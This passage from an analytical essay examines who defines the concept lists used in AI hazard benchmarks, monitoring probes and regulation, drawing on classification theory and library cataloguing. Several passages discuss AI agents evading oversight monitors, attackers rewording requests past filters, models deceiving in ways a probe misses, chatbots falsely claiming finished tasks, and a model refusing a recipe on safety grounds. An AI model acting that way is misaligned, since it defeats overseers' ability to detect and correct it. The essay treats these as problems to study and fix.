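These are good reasons to withhold training examples, probe weights and thresholds, but weaker reasons to withhold definitions. OpenAI published its definition of covert actions, and it is hard to see how that would help anyone evade detection. A laboratory can also show selected outsiders what it keeps from the public. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, reported on three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring with deep access. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial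 and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The testing concerned coverage more than vocabulary, but similar access could let an outsider examine a secret list of concepts.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a voluntary scheme, begun in September 2026, under which the company publishes reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, starting with six from the previous six months. The reports give outsiders more information than they had before, but OpenAI decides what counts as misalignment. Behaviour outside its definition would probably go unreported, even when it might show that the definition is too narrow.

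### An industry list: AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, a consortium that runs standard benchmarks for AI systems. Version 1.1 has twelve categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical and nuclear ones
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- privacy, intellectual property and defamation
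- sexual content
- specialised advice, for example on health or money

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) presented an earlier, slightly different list. It defined 13 categories but had tests for only seven. Elections were a separate category, whereas the later version treats election advice as a kind of specialised advice. The tests covered one situation, in which an adult user, assumed to be typical, malicious or vulnerable, chats in English with a general-purpose assistant.

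According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the working group behind the benchmark included engineers and other specialists from six large technology companies: Microsoft, Meta, Google, Qualcomm, Intel and NVIDIA. Academics from Columbia, Stanford and TU Eindhoven also belonged to it, as did people from civil society. People from NASA and the European Commission's AI Office also contributed to version 1.0. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* calls it the first AI risk benchmark developed with broad involvement from leading companies, academia and civil society.

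*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* invited researchers, engineers and practitioners who work on AI safety to take part, and joining was fairly easy for them. The invitation was not aimed at teachers, although a teacher who had watched pupils use chatbots for a year could have contributed useful knowledge about vulnerable users.

Categories were put on the list mostly because the law prohibits the activities they cover. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, explains that the taxonomy uses the word "hazard" because it focuses on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions. Illegality is a practical test for a group whose members come from many countries and would struggle to agree on morals. It explains the crime categories well, but it is a weaker explanation for including sexual content, which is legal between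 adults in much of the world, or specialised advice, where the danger is that someone will rely on a bad answer.

Legality as a criterion also leaves out much of what laboratories look for, such as a chatbot flattering its user or pretending to have finished a task, neither of which breaks the law. The benchmark grades the content of replies, so a model could do very well on all twelve categories and still deceive the people who use it for work. The word "safety" in the benchmark's title could therefore mislead someone comparing models, because it sounds more general than the categories are.

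The best reason for an industry list is that it makes results comparable. Suppose one company counts only slurs as hate and reports that 1% of its model's replies contain it. A second company also counts stereotypes and reports 3%. A buyer can't tell from these figures which model is safer, and either company could improve its score by changing its definition. If both used the same definition and test questions, the buyer could compare the models. MLCommons publishes its definitions but keeps the official test prompts private so that developers can't train their models on them.

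However, each time the group adds or redefines a category, new scores stop being comparable with old ones, so the more people rely on the benchmark, the more reason the group has not to change it. This makes lag more likely, where the vocabulary stays fixed while behaviour changes. Several members of the group also sell the models that the benchmark grades, or the chips those models run on. This creates an obvious opening for capture, where the interests of whoever keeps the list shape what is on it. Nothing in the published material shows that a company blocked a category, but such material probably wouldn't show it even if one had.

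### China: 31 risks and a keyword library

China's list is longer and more detailed than any of the others here. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Its appendix names 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming the national image; promoting ethnic hatred |
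| Discrimination | 9 | By sex, age, occupation, health or region of origin |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets; infringing intellectual property |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation; invasion of privacy; endangering mental health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine |

The number 31 is a little arbitrary, since violence, obscenity and pornography share one entry, while damage to a person's reputation and damage to their honour have one each. Four entries are catch-alls, such as "other types of discriminatory content", so the list can cover a new kind of discrimination without naming it. The last group includes inaccuracy, defined as gross inconsistency with common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception". Someone has to decide whose perception is mainstream, and a correct but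 unpopular claim could be classed as inaccurate.

The standard names these 31 risks but gives hardly any definitions. Its terminology section defines seven terms, including "training data" and "classification model", but none of the risks. Under the reference method for testing, companies that offer AI services have to write their own procedures and criteria for recognising each risk. Each company therefore works out what the state's chosen terms cover, presumably taking into account what officials will accept.

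The keyword library works similarly. A company should have at least 10,000 keywords and update them at least once a week. It needs at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, or 2,500 in total. The company can choose the topics of the other 7,500 or more. A cautious company could use nearly all of them for politics, and a company with many teenage users might use more for violence.

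These figures appear in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires companies to filter all training data and lists keywords as one possible method, alongside classifiers and manual checks. But if a model runs on a user's own device, companies must use keyword libraries or similar technology to review its output. Standards with the code GB/T are formally voluntary, but this one supports the registration process for AI services that can shape public opinion, so a company seeking registration has good reason to follow the appendix too. An editor's note to the English translation, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

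The same list is used to screen training data, test models and restrict users, with different thresholds and consequences for each. A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. A user who repeatedly enters prohibited material can lose access to the service.

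One part of the standard guards against excessive caution. Companies should keep at least 500 questions that a model must not refuse to answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. They should also keep at least 500 questions that the model must refuse. The first set makes it harder for a company to avoid risk by blocking every question about politics. However, it does not require candid answers, so a model could pass by replying to all 500 with official phrases.

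The Standardization Administration of China lists 41 organisations that drafted the standard. More than half are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The rest are mostly universities and state bodies, one of them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Industry lists and government lists are therefore less distinct than they seem. Companies that would have to follow the rules helped to draft them, as they did at MLCommons, but here they worked under a committee that answers to the state. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* translates an earlier version that the authorities issued for feedback.

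### Europe and the United States

The European Union's much shorter list is in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It names four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

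The definitions focus on scale. Harmful manipulation, for instance, covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that persuades one lonely person to stop seeing friends would not obviously qualify, though China's standard has an entry for endangering someone's mental health. The narrower scope may be reasonable, because the code was written for disasters and other European laws deal with individual harm. Companies also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four, which is more useful than an ordinary "other" category that nobody is assigned to fill.

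The United States has instead used the government's power as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". As Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order does not apply to sales to other customers, although a company may not want to maintain two versions of a model.

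The order's vocabulary has only two terms, and both are hard to apply. The order calls for models that don't favour "ideological dogmas", gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example, and names concepts it associates with this, such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Supporters can point to a real failure that the order cites, in which a model changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them. But a definition of neutrality that takes all its examples from one side's opponents reflects that side's standpoint. An agency official could easily recognise the kind of violation the order describes, but would have little guidance on a model that leaned the other way.

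The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, had to turn the principles into contract terms. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update purchasing policies. It also requires them to give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that companies could lose federal contracts if their models broke the guidelines. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own mandatory purchasing policy in May, after the deadline, and applied it to the agency that manages the country's nuclear weapons. OMB's guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

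Unlike laboratories and industry groups, governments can claim the legal authority to impose a list. A company can quietly drop a category that drives customers away unless a law or contract requires it, and in a democracy voters and courts can hold the people who wrote the requirement to account. This is a strong argument for letting governments decide which harms a company may not ignore, but a weaker one for letting them define political terms. A government that can require a category for weapons can also require one for "harming the national image", and companies may block more than the rule requires to be safe.

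### Who can change an entry

The lists differ at least as much in how people can challenge them as in what they contain.

| Chooser | Number of terms | Are the definitions public? | Who can contest an entry? | How does the list change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for scheming | One measured concept and two research categories | Yes, for covert actions | Company staff and invited evaluators | The company revises it after research or incidents |
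| Anthropic, for its weapons filter | One broad subject with many rules | In outline | Company staff and invited testers | The company rewrites the rules and retrains the classifiers |
| MLCommons | 12 | Yes | Members of the working group | New versions |
| China | 31 risks and at least 10,000 keywords | Names only; companies write the criteria | Drafting organisations, and others when a draft is open for feedback | A new edition of the standard; weekly updates to keywords |
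| European Union | 4, plus any that a company identifies | Yes | Participants in the drafting process | Periodic review |
| United States | 2 | Yes, in broad terms | Agency staff can report outputs | A new order or new guidance |

A list's length is a poor guide to how much it controls. The two American principles could apply to almost any answer about history or society, while many of China's keywords may each match only a single phrase.

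As the fourth column shows, people who have no role in writing the lists have few ways to contest them. Several of these systems let people complain about an output, which is different from contesting a category. China's standard requires companies to accept complaints from the public, and OMB requires agencies to accept reports from their own staff. These requirements are useful when a model breaks the rules, but they do little for someone who thinks a rule is wrong, or for a user whose harmless question was refused because a category was too broad. Some developers have asked the public for input into a model's rules, but those exercises were separate from the lists here.

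### The candidates that were rejected

A published list shows what its authors agreed on. Knowing what they rejected, and why, would also help readers judge whether they chose well.

The EU's code is a partial exception, because its drafters published several versions and readers can see what they removed. The first version, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. The final version lists four that every signatory must assess, and leaves out large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. Campaigners objected at the time to dropping discrimination from the list. The two versions of the MLCommons list show a smaller change of the same kind, in how they treat elections. Even Guide Labs, which left the decision to a model, reported how many clusters it had discarded.

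Nothing comparable exists for the laboratories' monitoring lists. If a concept is missing from a set of probes, outsiders can't tell why. The team may not have thought of it, may have judged it too rare to matter, or may have built a probe that didn't work. The concept may also have been inconvenient, as a probe for flattery might be at a company whose users like being flattered. An oversight would call for wider consultation and a failed probe for better research, while inconvenience would be a reason to take the choice away from the company.

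## What theories of classification predict

Most published hazard lists give no reasons for including their terms. Librarians call such a reason "warrant", and they have argued for more than a century about what counts as a good one. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have since studied what happens once a classification scheme is in use. Most of this work is about books, diseases or exam scores, but it predicts nine ways a concept vocabulary for an AI system can fail.

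### Literary warrant and user warrant

In 1911 E. Wyndham Hulme, the librarian of the British Patent Office, considered whether libraries should arrange their chemistry books by the periodic table. He decided against it because there were almost no books about single elements, not even iron or gold, as Hjørland recounts in *Literary warrant (and other kinds of warrant)* (2007). For Hulme, a heading needed literary warrant, meaning that books on the subject already existed. A concept can instead be included because it has user warrant, meaning that people often ask for information about it.

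Literary warrant and user warrant can favour different terms. Suppose a company wants a list of legal concepts for a chatbot. Lawyers have written a great deal about promissory estoppel, so the term has plenty of literary warrant, but few tenants have ever typed it. Many might ask what to do about a landlord who won't answer the phone, which is unlikely to be a heading in any treatise. According to *Literary Warrant* (Barité, 2018), the information scientist F. W. Lancaster argued in 1977 that user warrant could be more valuable than literary warrant for building an efficient search vocabulary.

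Guide Labs relied mainly on a form of literary warrant, since it mined most of its concepts from text. Hjørland points out that a scheme built from one set of documents is poorly suited to classifying other kinds of documents. This is a problem for monitoring because the log of an AI agent deleting files doesn't look much like a web page or a mathematics paper.

Any warrant therefore leaves out whatever is missing from the evidence it is based on. Barité mentions a thesaurus of information science that had a term for the Netherlands but none for Portugal or Romania, because the publications behind it had not covered those countries. User warrant would have added Portugal once enough people asked about it, but people don't ask about things they haven't noticed, such as a chatbot successfully deceiving them.

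Lag has a similar cause. Under literary warrant, a new term has to wait until people have written about its subject and editors have revised the list. Barité asks whether a catalogue should have waited for a body of literature before adding a term for the attacks of September 2001. The delay affects old terms too. Diseases that have disappeared still have large literatures, so a simple count of publications would never justify removing their names.

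### What omission does to a test score

Suppose a company's AI agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year, and 100 of them fit none of the labels its monitor uses. The monitor catches 95% of each labeled kind and none of the rest, so it catches 0.95 × 900 = 855 incidents, or 85.5% of the total. But the company built its tests from the same list of labels, so every test case belongs to a labeled kind and the monitor scores 95% on them. If the monitor caught every incident that fits a label, it would score 100% and still miss the other 100.

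If reviewers also look at a random 5% of unflagged activity, as OpenAI's reportedly do, their sample has about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one of the 100 incidents. With only 10 incidents, the chance falls to about 40%.

The reviewer also has to realise that something is wrong. Let r be the probability of that when a reviewer sees one of these incidents, and n the number of incidents. Then

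P(at least one discovery) = 1 − (1 − 0.05r)^n

With r = 0.5, this is about 92% for 100 incidents and 22% for 10. If a reviewer checks each case against the monitor's own list, r could be close to zero, and even a much larger sample would hardly help. Asking reviewers whether anything looks odd before showing them the list would probably be better.

### "Not elsewhere classified"

Adding an "other" category seems to solve the problem by giving every incident a category. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, explain why real schemes need one. An ideal classification would follow consistent principles, put each thing in exactly one category and cover everything in its field. Bowker and Star had not found a working system that met these requirements and doubted that any could.

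The members of a catch-all category may have nothing in common except that they fit nowhere else. One serious case can sit among hundreds of trivial ones, and little can be learned about either from the size of the category. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) cites the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which puts jobs into "not elsewhere classified" groups when too few people hold them. Star observes that this rule makes "Prime Minister" an insignificant leftover. Frequency is a poor guide to importance, which matters for AI monitoring because the worst incidents are likely to be rare.

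The International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to record causes of death, spreads uncertain cases across many categories. Bowker and Star found "not elsewhere classified" throughout it, but never as a top-level category. This keeps the statistics usable, but it could also hide something new. If reviewers filed 30 cases of an unfamiliar kind of AI sabotage under "other cyber", "other deception" and "other data loss", each category might grow by only ten, giving people little reason to investigate.

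### People who do not fit

A bad category does more harm when it is attached to a person. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the way a scheme can twist a life that doesn't match it. Under apartheid, South African officials assigned people to one of four main racial groups, which determined where they could live, work and go to school. Many people didn't fit neatly into any of the groups. More than 100,000 appealed against their classification, and officials rejected most of the appeals.

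Apartheid's categories were meant to favour one group, but categories can also reflect one group's standpoint without anyone intending it. People define a category around the cases they know best, and everyone else then looks like an exception or an error. One early name for AIDS was "gay-related immune deficiency". Star notes that cases among blood transfusion recipients remained an unclassified puzzle for several years.

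Training can make a skew like this worse. In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir describe a collection of images in which cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on it increased the disparity to 68%. A classifier for "aggressive" speech could similarly exaggerate its labellers' impression that a dialect is slightly rude.

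Bowker and Star think that every category inevitably "valorizes some point of view and silences another". If they are right, a developer can't find a neutral vocabulary, and would do better to find out whose cases a definition was based on and let people whose cases were left out challenge it.

### People who respond to the label

Unlike the things discussed so far, people often change when they are classified, and the classification then has to change as well. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) describes how a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970. Patients at first had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had come to expect patients to have many.

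In Hacking's account, the classification produced this effect by interacting with four other elements: the people classified, the institutions, the experts, and what everyone takes to be known about the condition. Television talk shows showed viewers what a "multiple" was like, and therapists encouraged patients to reveal more personalities. Renaming a category is therefore unlikely to stop a loop if the clinics and experts carry on as before.

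Threshold drift can begin in the same way. In *Making Up People*, a London Review of Books essay, Hacking describes how autism went from a rare, narrowly defined disorder to a broad spectrum. Some autistic children grew into adults with fluent speech and a few remaining difficulties. People could then see that other, undiagnosed adults resembled them. Each case that enters a category becomes a comparison for the next, slightly milder one, so the boundary can move a long way without anyone deciding to move it.

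An early survey in the London district of Camberwell found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, while American surveys reported in 2006 found 57. Hacking notes a debate over whether autism had become more common or doctors had widened the definition and grown more alert to it. Wider definitions may well have helped people get support. They are a problem only when someone compares the two figures as if the label had kept its meaning. A company might make the same mistake by comparing this year's count of "toxic" messages with the count from five years ago.

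Hacking's idea about psychiatric patients may also apply to language models. A model can change in response to a label without understanding it, because its developers may train it on the classifier's scores. Hacking also later rejected the idea that "human kinds" form a distinct class, so his later view doesn't require a sharp line between people and everything else.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

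In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more they will distort both the number and the activity it is meant to measure. If a school's funding depends on exam results, for example, its teachers may spend the year on exam technique, which raises scores but may leave pupils learning less.

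Both laws predict avoidance, in which people change the wording or form of something so that a label no longer applies. Suppose 100 people a day ask a chatbot for help with a cyber-attack, and 90 of them use certain phrases. A filter for those phrases stops the 90, along with 30 computer security students, so three quarters of the people it stops are attackers. Then 60 of those attackers learn to reword their requests. The filter now stops only 30 attackers but still stops the 30 students, who had no reason to change their wording, so the share of attackers among the people it stops falls to half.

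Classifications can fail because people find ways around them. Bowker and Star describe nineteenth-century quarantine rules for ships that had called at ports on the way back from Mecca. A ship received a "clean bill of health" only after a costly delay, and a black market in the certificates soon appeared. With AI, this kind of avoidance may happen without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a model to lower its score on a "deception" probe, the score could fall because the model has become more honest or because it now deceives in ways the probe doesn't detect.

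Campbell's law also applies to the people who keep the list, and it predicts capture. A company that reports how often its model misbehaves will look better if its list leaves out a common fault or defines it narrowly. Nobody has to falsify a result, because each decision to drop a term can have a respectable reason, such as cost or unclear wording. Bowker and Star suggest that employers' reluctance to accept responsibility for unsafe workplaces was one reason records of occupational illness did not always match other medical classifications.

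### Does the measure capture the concept?

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought further questions from the social sciences to computing. Many of the things software is meant to measure are constructs, such as socioeconomic status, that nobody can observe directly. An analyst might infer socioeconomic status from income, but this would underestimate the status of a retired person with a paid-off house or a student with rich parents. A measure has construct validity if it measures the construct it is named after.

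No single test can establish that a measure captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach ask, among other things, whether a measure covers the relevant parts of the construct, agrees with other measures of it and avoids tracking something else. They also ask what happens when people use the measure. These checks are demanding for terms like "fairness" and "deception", because people disagree about what the construct is before they start measuring.

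Such checks are meant to find gaps between a probe's label and what it detects. A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, including anything that happens to accompany the concept. One trained on instructions to play a deceptive person might detect play-acting. It would still do well on a test drawn from the same examples, because the test would contain the same instructions. Running the probe on harmless fiction would be more informative, since a high score there would suggest that it responds to something other than deception.

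A precise number can obscure disagreement about what it measures. Bowker and Star borrow the phrase "the substitution of precision for validity" to describe forms that yield increasingly exact data while hiding the dispute over what the data mean. For example, a model's output could receive a deception score of 0.973 even if nobody has settled whether a white lie counts as deception.

A label can also fail because people skip the steps that give it its meaning. A psychiatrist normally diagnoses a delusion after interviewing the patient, considering their history, and ruling out beliefs that are ordinary in their community. A developer who asks a language model to mark messages as "delusional" uses the word without those steps, but readers may still trust the result as they would a diagnosis.

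### Training new words into a model

These theories mostly deal with lists of human words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that human words are too few for what AI models represent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and people still don't understand the general idea behind it, if there was one. But people can sometimes learn unfamiliar concepts from machines. Other researchers extracted some from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

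Familiar words can also mislead. If researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", people will tend to assume it tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the concept is the machine's and may only partly overlap with their own.

The proposed method, neologism learning, adds a made-up word w to the model's vocabulary. The model represents each word it reads by a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts only the new one, E_w:

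choose E_w to minimise the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is a chosen response and y_r is a rejected one. The loss L falls as the model favours the chosen response more. The word therefore comes to mean whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The rest of the model stays frozen, so its behaviour doesn't change on prompts without the word.

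Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma model with three new words. The first was for length, and the prompts requested between 400 and 1,000 words. Gemma had never met the requested length before, and with the new word it did so much more often.

The second new word was for diversity. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had about a 20% chance of including the right answer. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance (1 − (8/9)^10 ≈ 0.69). The new word made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

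The third word stood for a good response as scored by Gemma, and those scores determined which responses were chosen and which were rejected. When asked for an extremely "good" answer, Gemma gave answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not good" one. In one of the "not good" answers, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested seven more words, including ones for short, flattering and wrong answers. They measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour toward the training examples:

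gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

The average was 92%, although the word for long answers scored only 36%. The researchers also asked the model what the new words meant. For a word trained on single-sentence answers, it gave "lack" as one synonym, which seemed to be a mistake. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

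Critics might reply that people don't need new words because they can describe a new idea at greater length in existing language. Hewitt and colleagues answer that anyone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but the later experiments partly support the critics. When the researchers replaced each new word with the model's own English description of it, the description closed 83% of the gap, not far below 92%.

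Nearly all the words also stood for ideas people can already name. The experiments are decent evidence that a trained word can control a model, but much weaker evidence that it can express a concept no human has. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both papers, acknowledges that it is still unknown under what conditions models can explain such words.

### Who would control the new words?

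No one controls what an ordinary word means, and people with no official position can change its meaning. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of activists who campaigned for a concept of rape that included assault by a spouse. The meaning of a trained word depends instead on whoever selects the chosen and rejected responses. In these experiments, that was the research team, together with the models that wrote or scored many of the responses. Users could put the word in a prompt, but they couldn't change its meaning by using it differently.

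Rudolph and colleagues raise a related concern about removing bias from language models. This currently relies mostly on tailored interventions that depend on the designers' choices, which the term "de-biasing" can make sound purely technical. New words could be even harder to challenge, because an outsider who disagreed with a company's trained word for "harmful" would find only a list of numbers instead of a definition.

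Neologism learning could therefore reduce omission while making a built-in standpoint or capture harder to detect. It also can't name a danger that nobody has noticed, since someone or something has to pick out the examples first. Publishing the response pairs would let outsiders see what a word was trained to mean and argue about particular cases. The model's own explanation would be a less reliable check, because few people would guess that "lack" meant "keep it short".

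## What library catalogues show about fixed subject terms

Libraries have used fixed lists of subject terms since the nineteenth century, long enough for several of the failures that theorists predict to happen and for librarians to try to fix them. Libraries also publish their lists, and often their reasons for changing them, so outsiders can follow a dispute from start to finish.

### How headings and class numbers work

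A subject heading is an approved term that a cataloguer attaches to the record of a book. The Library of Congress, whose list most American academic libraries use, gives the example of soft drinks. One author writes "soda pop", another "soft drink" and a third "soda". The library makes one of these the heading and points the others to it, so a reader who starts from any of them finds all the books. An entry can also have links to broader, narrower and related headings, and a scope note that explains what the heading covers.

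Cataloguers follow intricate rules to combine approved parts into longer headings, such as "Art, Renaissance--Italy--Florence". In *Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings*, Miller (2026) explains that "Art, Early Renaissance--Italy--History" is invalid because "History" can't follow certain kinds of art heading. Miller's checking program applies the written rules directly and uses a language model only for questions that can't be answered from a list, such as whether a heading names the art of a particular period.

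A class number gives a book its place on the shelf. In the Dewey Decimal Classification, each digit narrows the subject: 500 is science, 590 is animals and 599 is mammals. A book can have several subject headings but usually only one class number, because a printed copy can stand in only one place. This is awkward for subjects that cross disciplines. Howard and Knowlton point out in *Browsing through Bias* (2018) that researchers in African American studies or LGBTQIA studies have to browse many separate parts of a library that uses the Library of Congress Classification.

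The Library of Congress's list of subject headings spread because sharing it saves work. In 1901 the library began selling printed catalogue cards that included the headings. If 1,000 libraries buy the same book and cataloguing it takes half an hour, a shared record saves almost 500 hours. The blog Everybody's Libraries adds that shared headings let libraries exchange records and search each other's collections, and that few libraries could afford to maintain their own list. Most therefore accept the headings chosen by the Library of Congress, whose main users are members of Congress.

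### Dewey's religion class

Melvil Dewey published his classification in 1876 and gave religion the numbers 200 to 299. The Bible and Christianity got 220 to 289, and all other religions shared 290 to 299. Judaism eventually got 296 and Islam 297.

No religion can run out of room, because a classifier can always add decimals. The Quran's number is 297.122, while the Bible's is just 220. The harm comes more from what the arrangement implies, since the 290s grouped religions that had little in common except not being Christian, and 200 meant both religion in general and Christianity in general. The division probably suited the collection at Amherst College, where Dewey worked, so it may have had good literary warrant there, but it suited a library in Cairo or Delhi much less well.

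Dewey's later editors corrected part of this. In 1996 they moved general works on Christianity from 200 to 230 and expanded the numbers for Judaism and Islam. In 2003 they assigned 201–209 to topics that all religions share. But the Bible and Christianity still occupy the 220s through the 280s. The Universal Decimal Classification, which began as an adaptation of Dewey's scheme, went further in 2000, rebuilding its religion class to give Buddhism, Judaism, Christianity and Islam a main division each. A fairer arrangement was possible, but every library that adopts one has to relabel and move its books.

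### Where to put homosexuality

The Dewey Decimal Classification first listed homosexuality in 1932, under mental derangements and abnormal psychology. An edition from the early 1950s also listed it under the study of the sexes in society, and the 1989 edition added a listing under social problems. The editors did not put it under sexual relations, now the preferred location, until 1996. They kept a medical number for books that treat homosexuality as a disorder or argue against that view, and told classifiers to choose another number if in doubt.

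Doctors had probably written much of the literature available in 1932, so a medical number would have been easy to defend on literary warrant. But the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973, and the preferred number came only in 1996, a lag of 23 years. Meanwhile, a novel or a history of gay life could be shelved beside books on mental illness because of a decision about a different kind of book.

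The Library of Congress had a similar problem with its headings, which linked homosexuality to "Sexual perversion" through a cross-reference. The library later removed the link, and in 2023 it changed the heading "Gays" to "Gay people".

### Berman's list and Knowlton's count

Sanford Berman, who became head cataloguer at the Hennepin County Library in Minnesota, proposed changes to 225 Library of Congress headings about people in a 1971 book. Some headings were plainly offensive, such as "Yellow peril". Others had objectionable links, such as one from "Gipsies" to "Rogues and vagabonds". Some reviewers praised the book, while others objected that the headings only reflected biased literature or that Berman was reading politics into a technical matter.

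Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, checked each proposal against the headings in the list as it stood in July 2003 and the cross-references in its printed 26th edition, then sorted the proposals by how closely the changes followed Berman's suggestions. The library had adopted 88 (39%) almost exactly as Berman proposed and 54 (24%) partly. For 80 (36%), it had made no change of the kind Berman wanted. These figures add up to 222, three short of the total.

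These figures cover the library's response to one critic, so they don't show what share of all its headings were biased. Some of the successes are also debatable. Berman had objected to "Jewish criminals" and suggested dropping such headings or adding others. The library kept the heading and added Catholic, Irish American, Mexican American and several other kinds of criminal. Knowlton counts this as following Berman's suggestion, but notes that there was still no heading for white criminals. The library was therefore still treating white people as the default that needed no label.

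Knowlton found the same pattern in the unchanged headings, where a religious term with no qualifier still usually meant the Christian version. Other refusals reflected ordinary disagreements, such as whether "Poor" should link to "Capitalism".

Changes were slow even when the library accepted them. The library deleted "Jewish question" in 1984, 13 years after Berman's book. Computerisation in 1986 made changes much easier because cataloguers no longer had to alter cards by hand.

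### How outsiders propose a heading

For the first half of the twentieth century, only the library's own cataloguers could propose headings. Now other libraries can propose them through a cooperative programme that began around 1993, and members of the public can email suggestions.

A proposal normally starts with a book that the existing headings can't describe. The proposer researches what people call the subject, cites reference works and drafts the entry. The library puts the proposal on a public monthly list and takes comments for about a month. Its specialists then decide. They accept most proposals and publish the reasons for any rejection.

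Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity*, studied the published rejections from July 2005 to December 2024. They found that the library often gave neutrality as a reason. Its manual asks for neutrality but defines it only as being "unbiased". In 2008 the library rejected "Water scarcity" because "Water-supply" required no judgement about how much water there was. In 2017 it rejected "Genocide denial" because "Genocide" covered both the positive and negative aspects of the topic. A reader looking for studies of denial would therefore have to search through everything on genocide.

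In 2024, the library rejected the heading "White flight", which describes the departure of white residents from neighbourhoods that are becoming more diverse. It said it had no pattern for headings that combine migration with a social reason, and that starting one might conflict with neutrality. Librarians pointed out that the list already had "Amenity migration", for people who move to more pleasant places. The library did not change its decision.

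Bailund and colleagues want the library to replace neutrality with equity as its standard, and they chose examples that support their case. They studied rejected proposals without a matching sample of accepted ones, so they can't show that politically charged proposals were rejected more often than others. But their examples do show that a demand for neutral terms can cause omissions, as with "Water-supply", which is neutral partly because it leaves out the problem the books are about.

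Outsiders have some influence on the process but no vote. More than 300 people emailed the library to oppose replacing "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" with "Gender-critical feminism", and the library cited their comments when it rejected the change. This is an encouraging example of consultation, but it also means an organised campaign can have a lot of influence.

### "Illegal aliens"

In 2014 a student group at Dartmouth College, the Coalition for Immigration Reform, Equality and DREAMers, objected to the heading "Illegal aliens" in the college catalogue. According to Dartmouth's *Students Persuade Library of Congress to Drop the I-Word* (2016), the college's librarians explained that the change had to come from the Library of Congress and encouraged the students to research an appeal. A cataloguer, John DeSantis, turned their research into a formal proposal.

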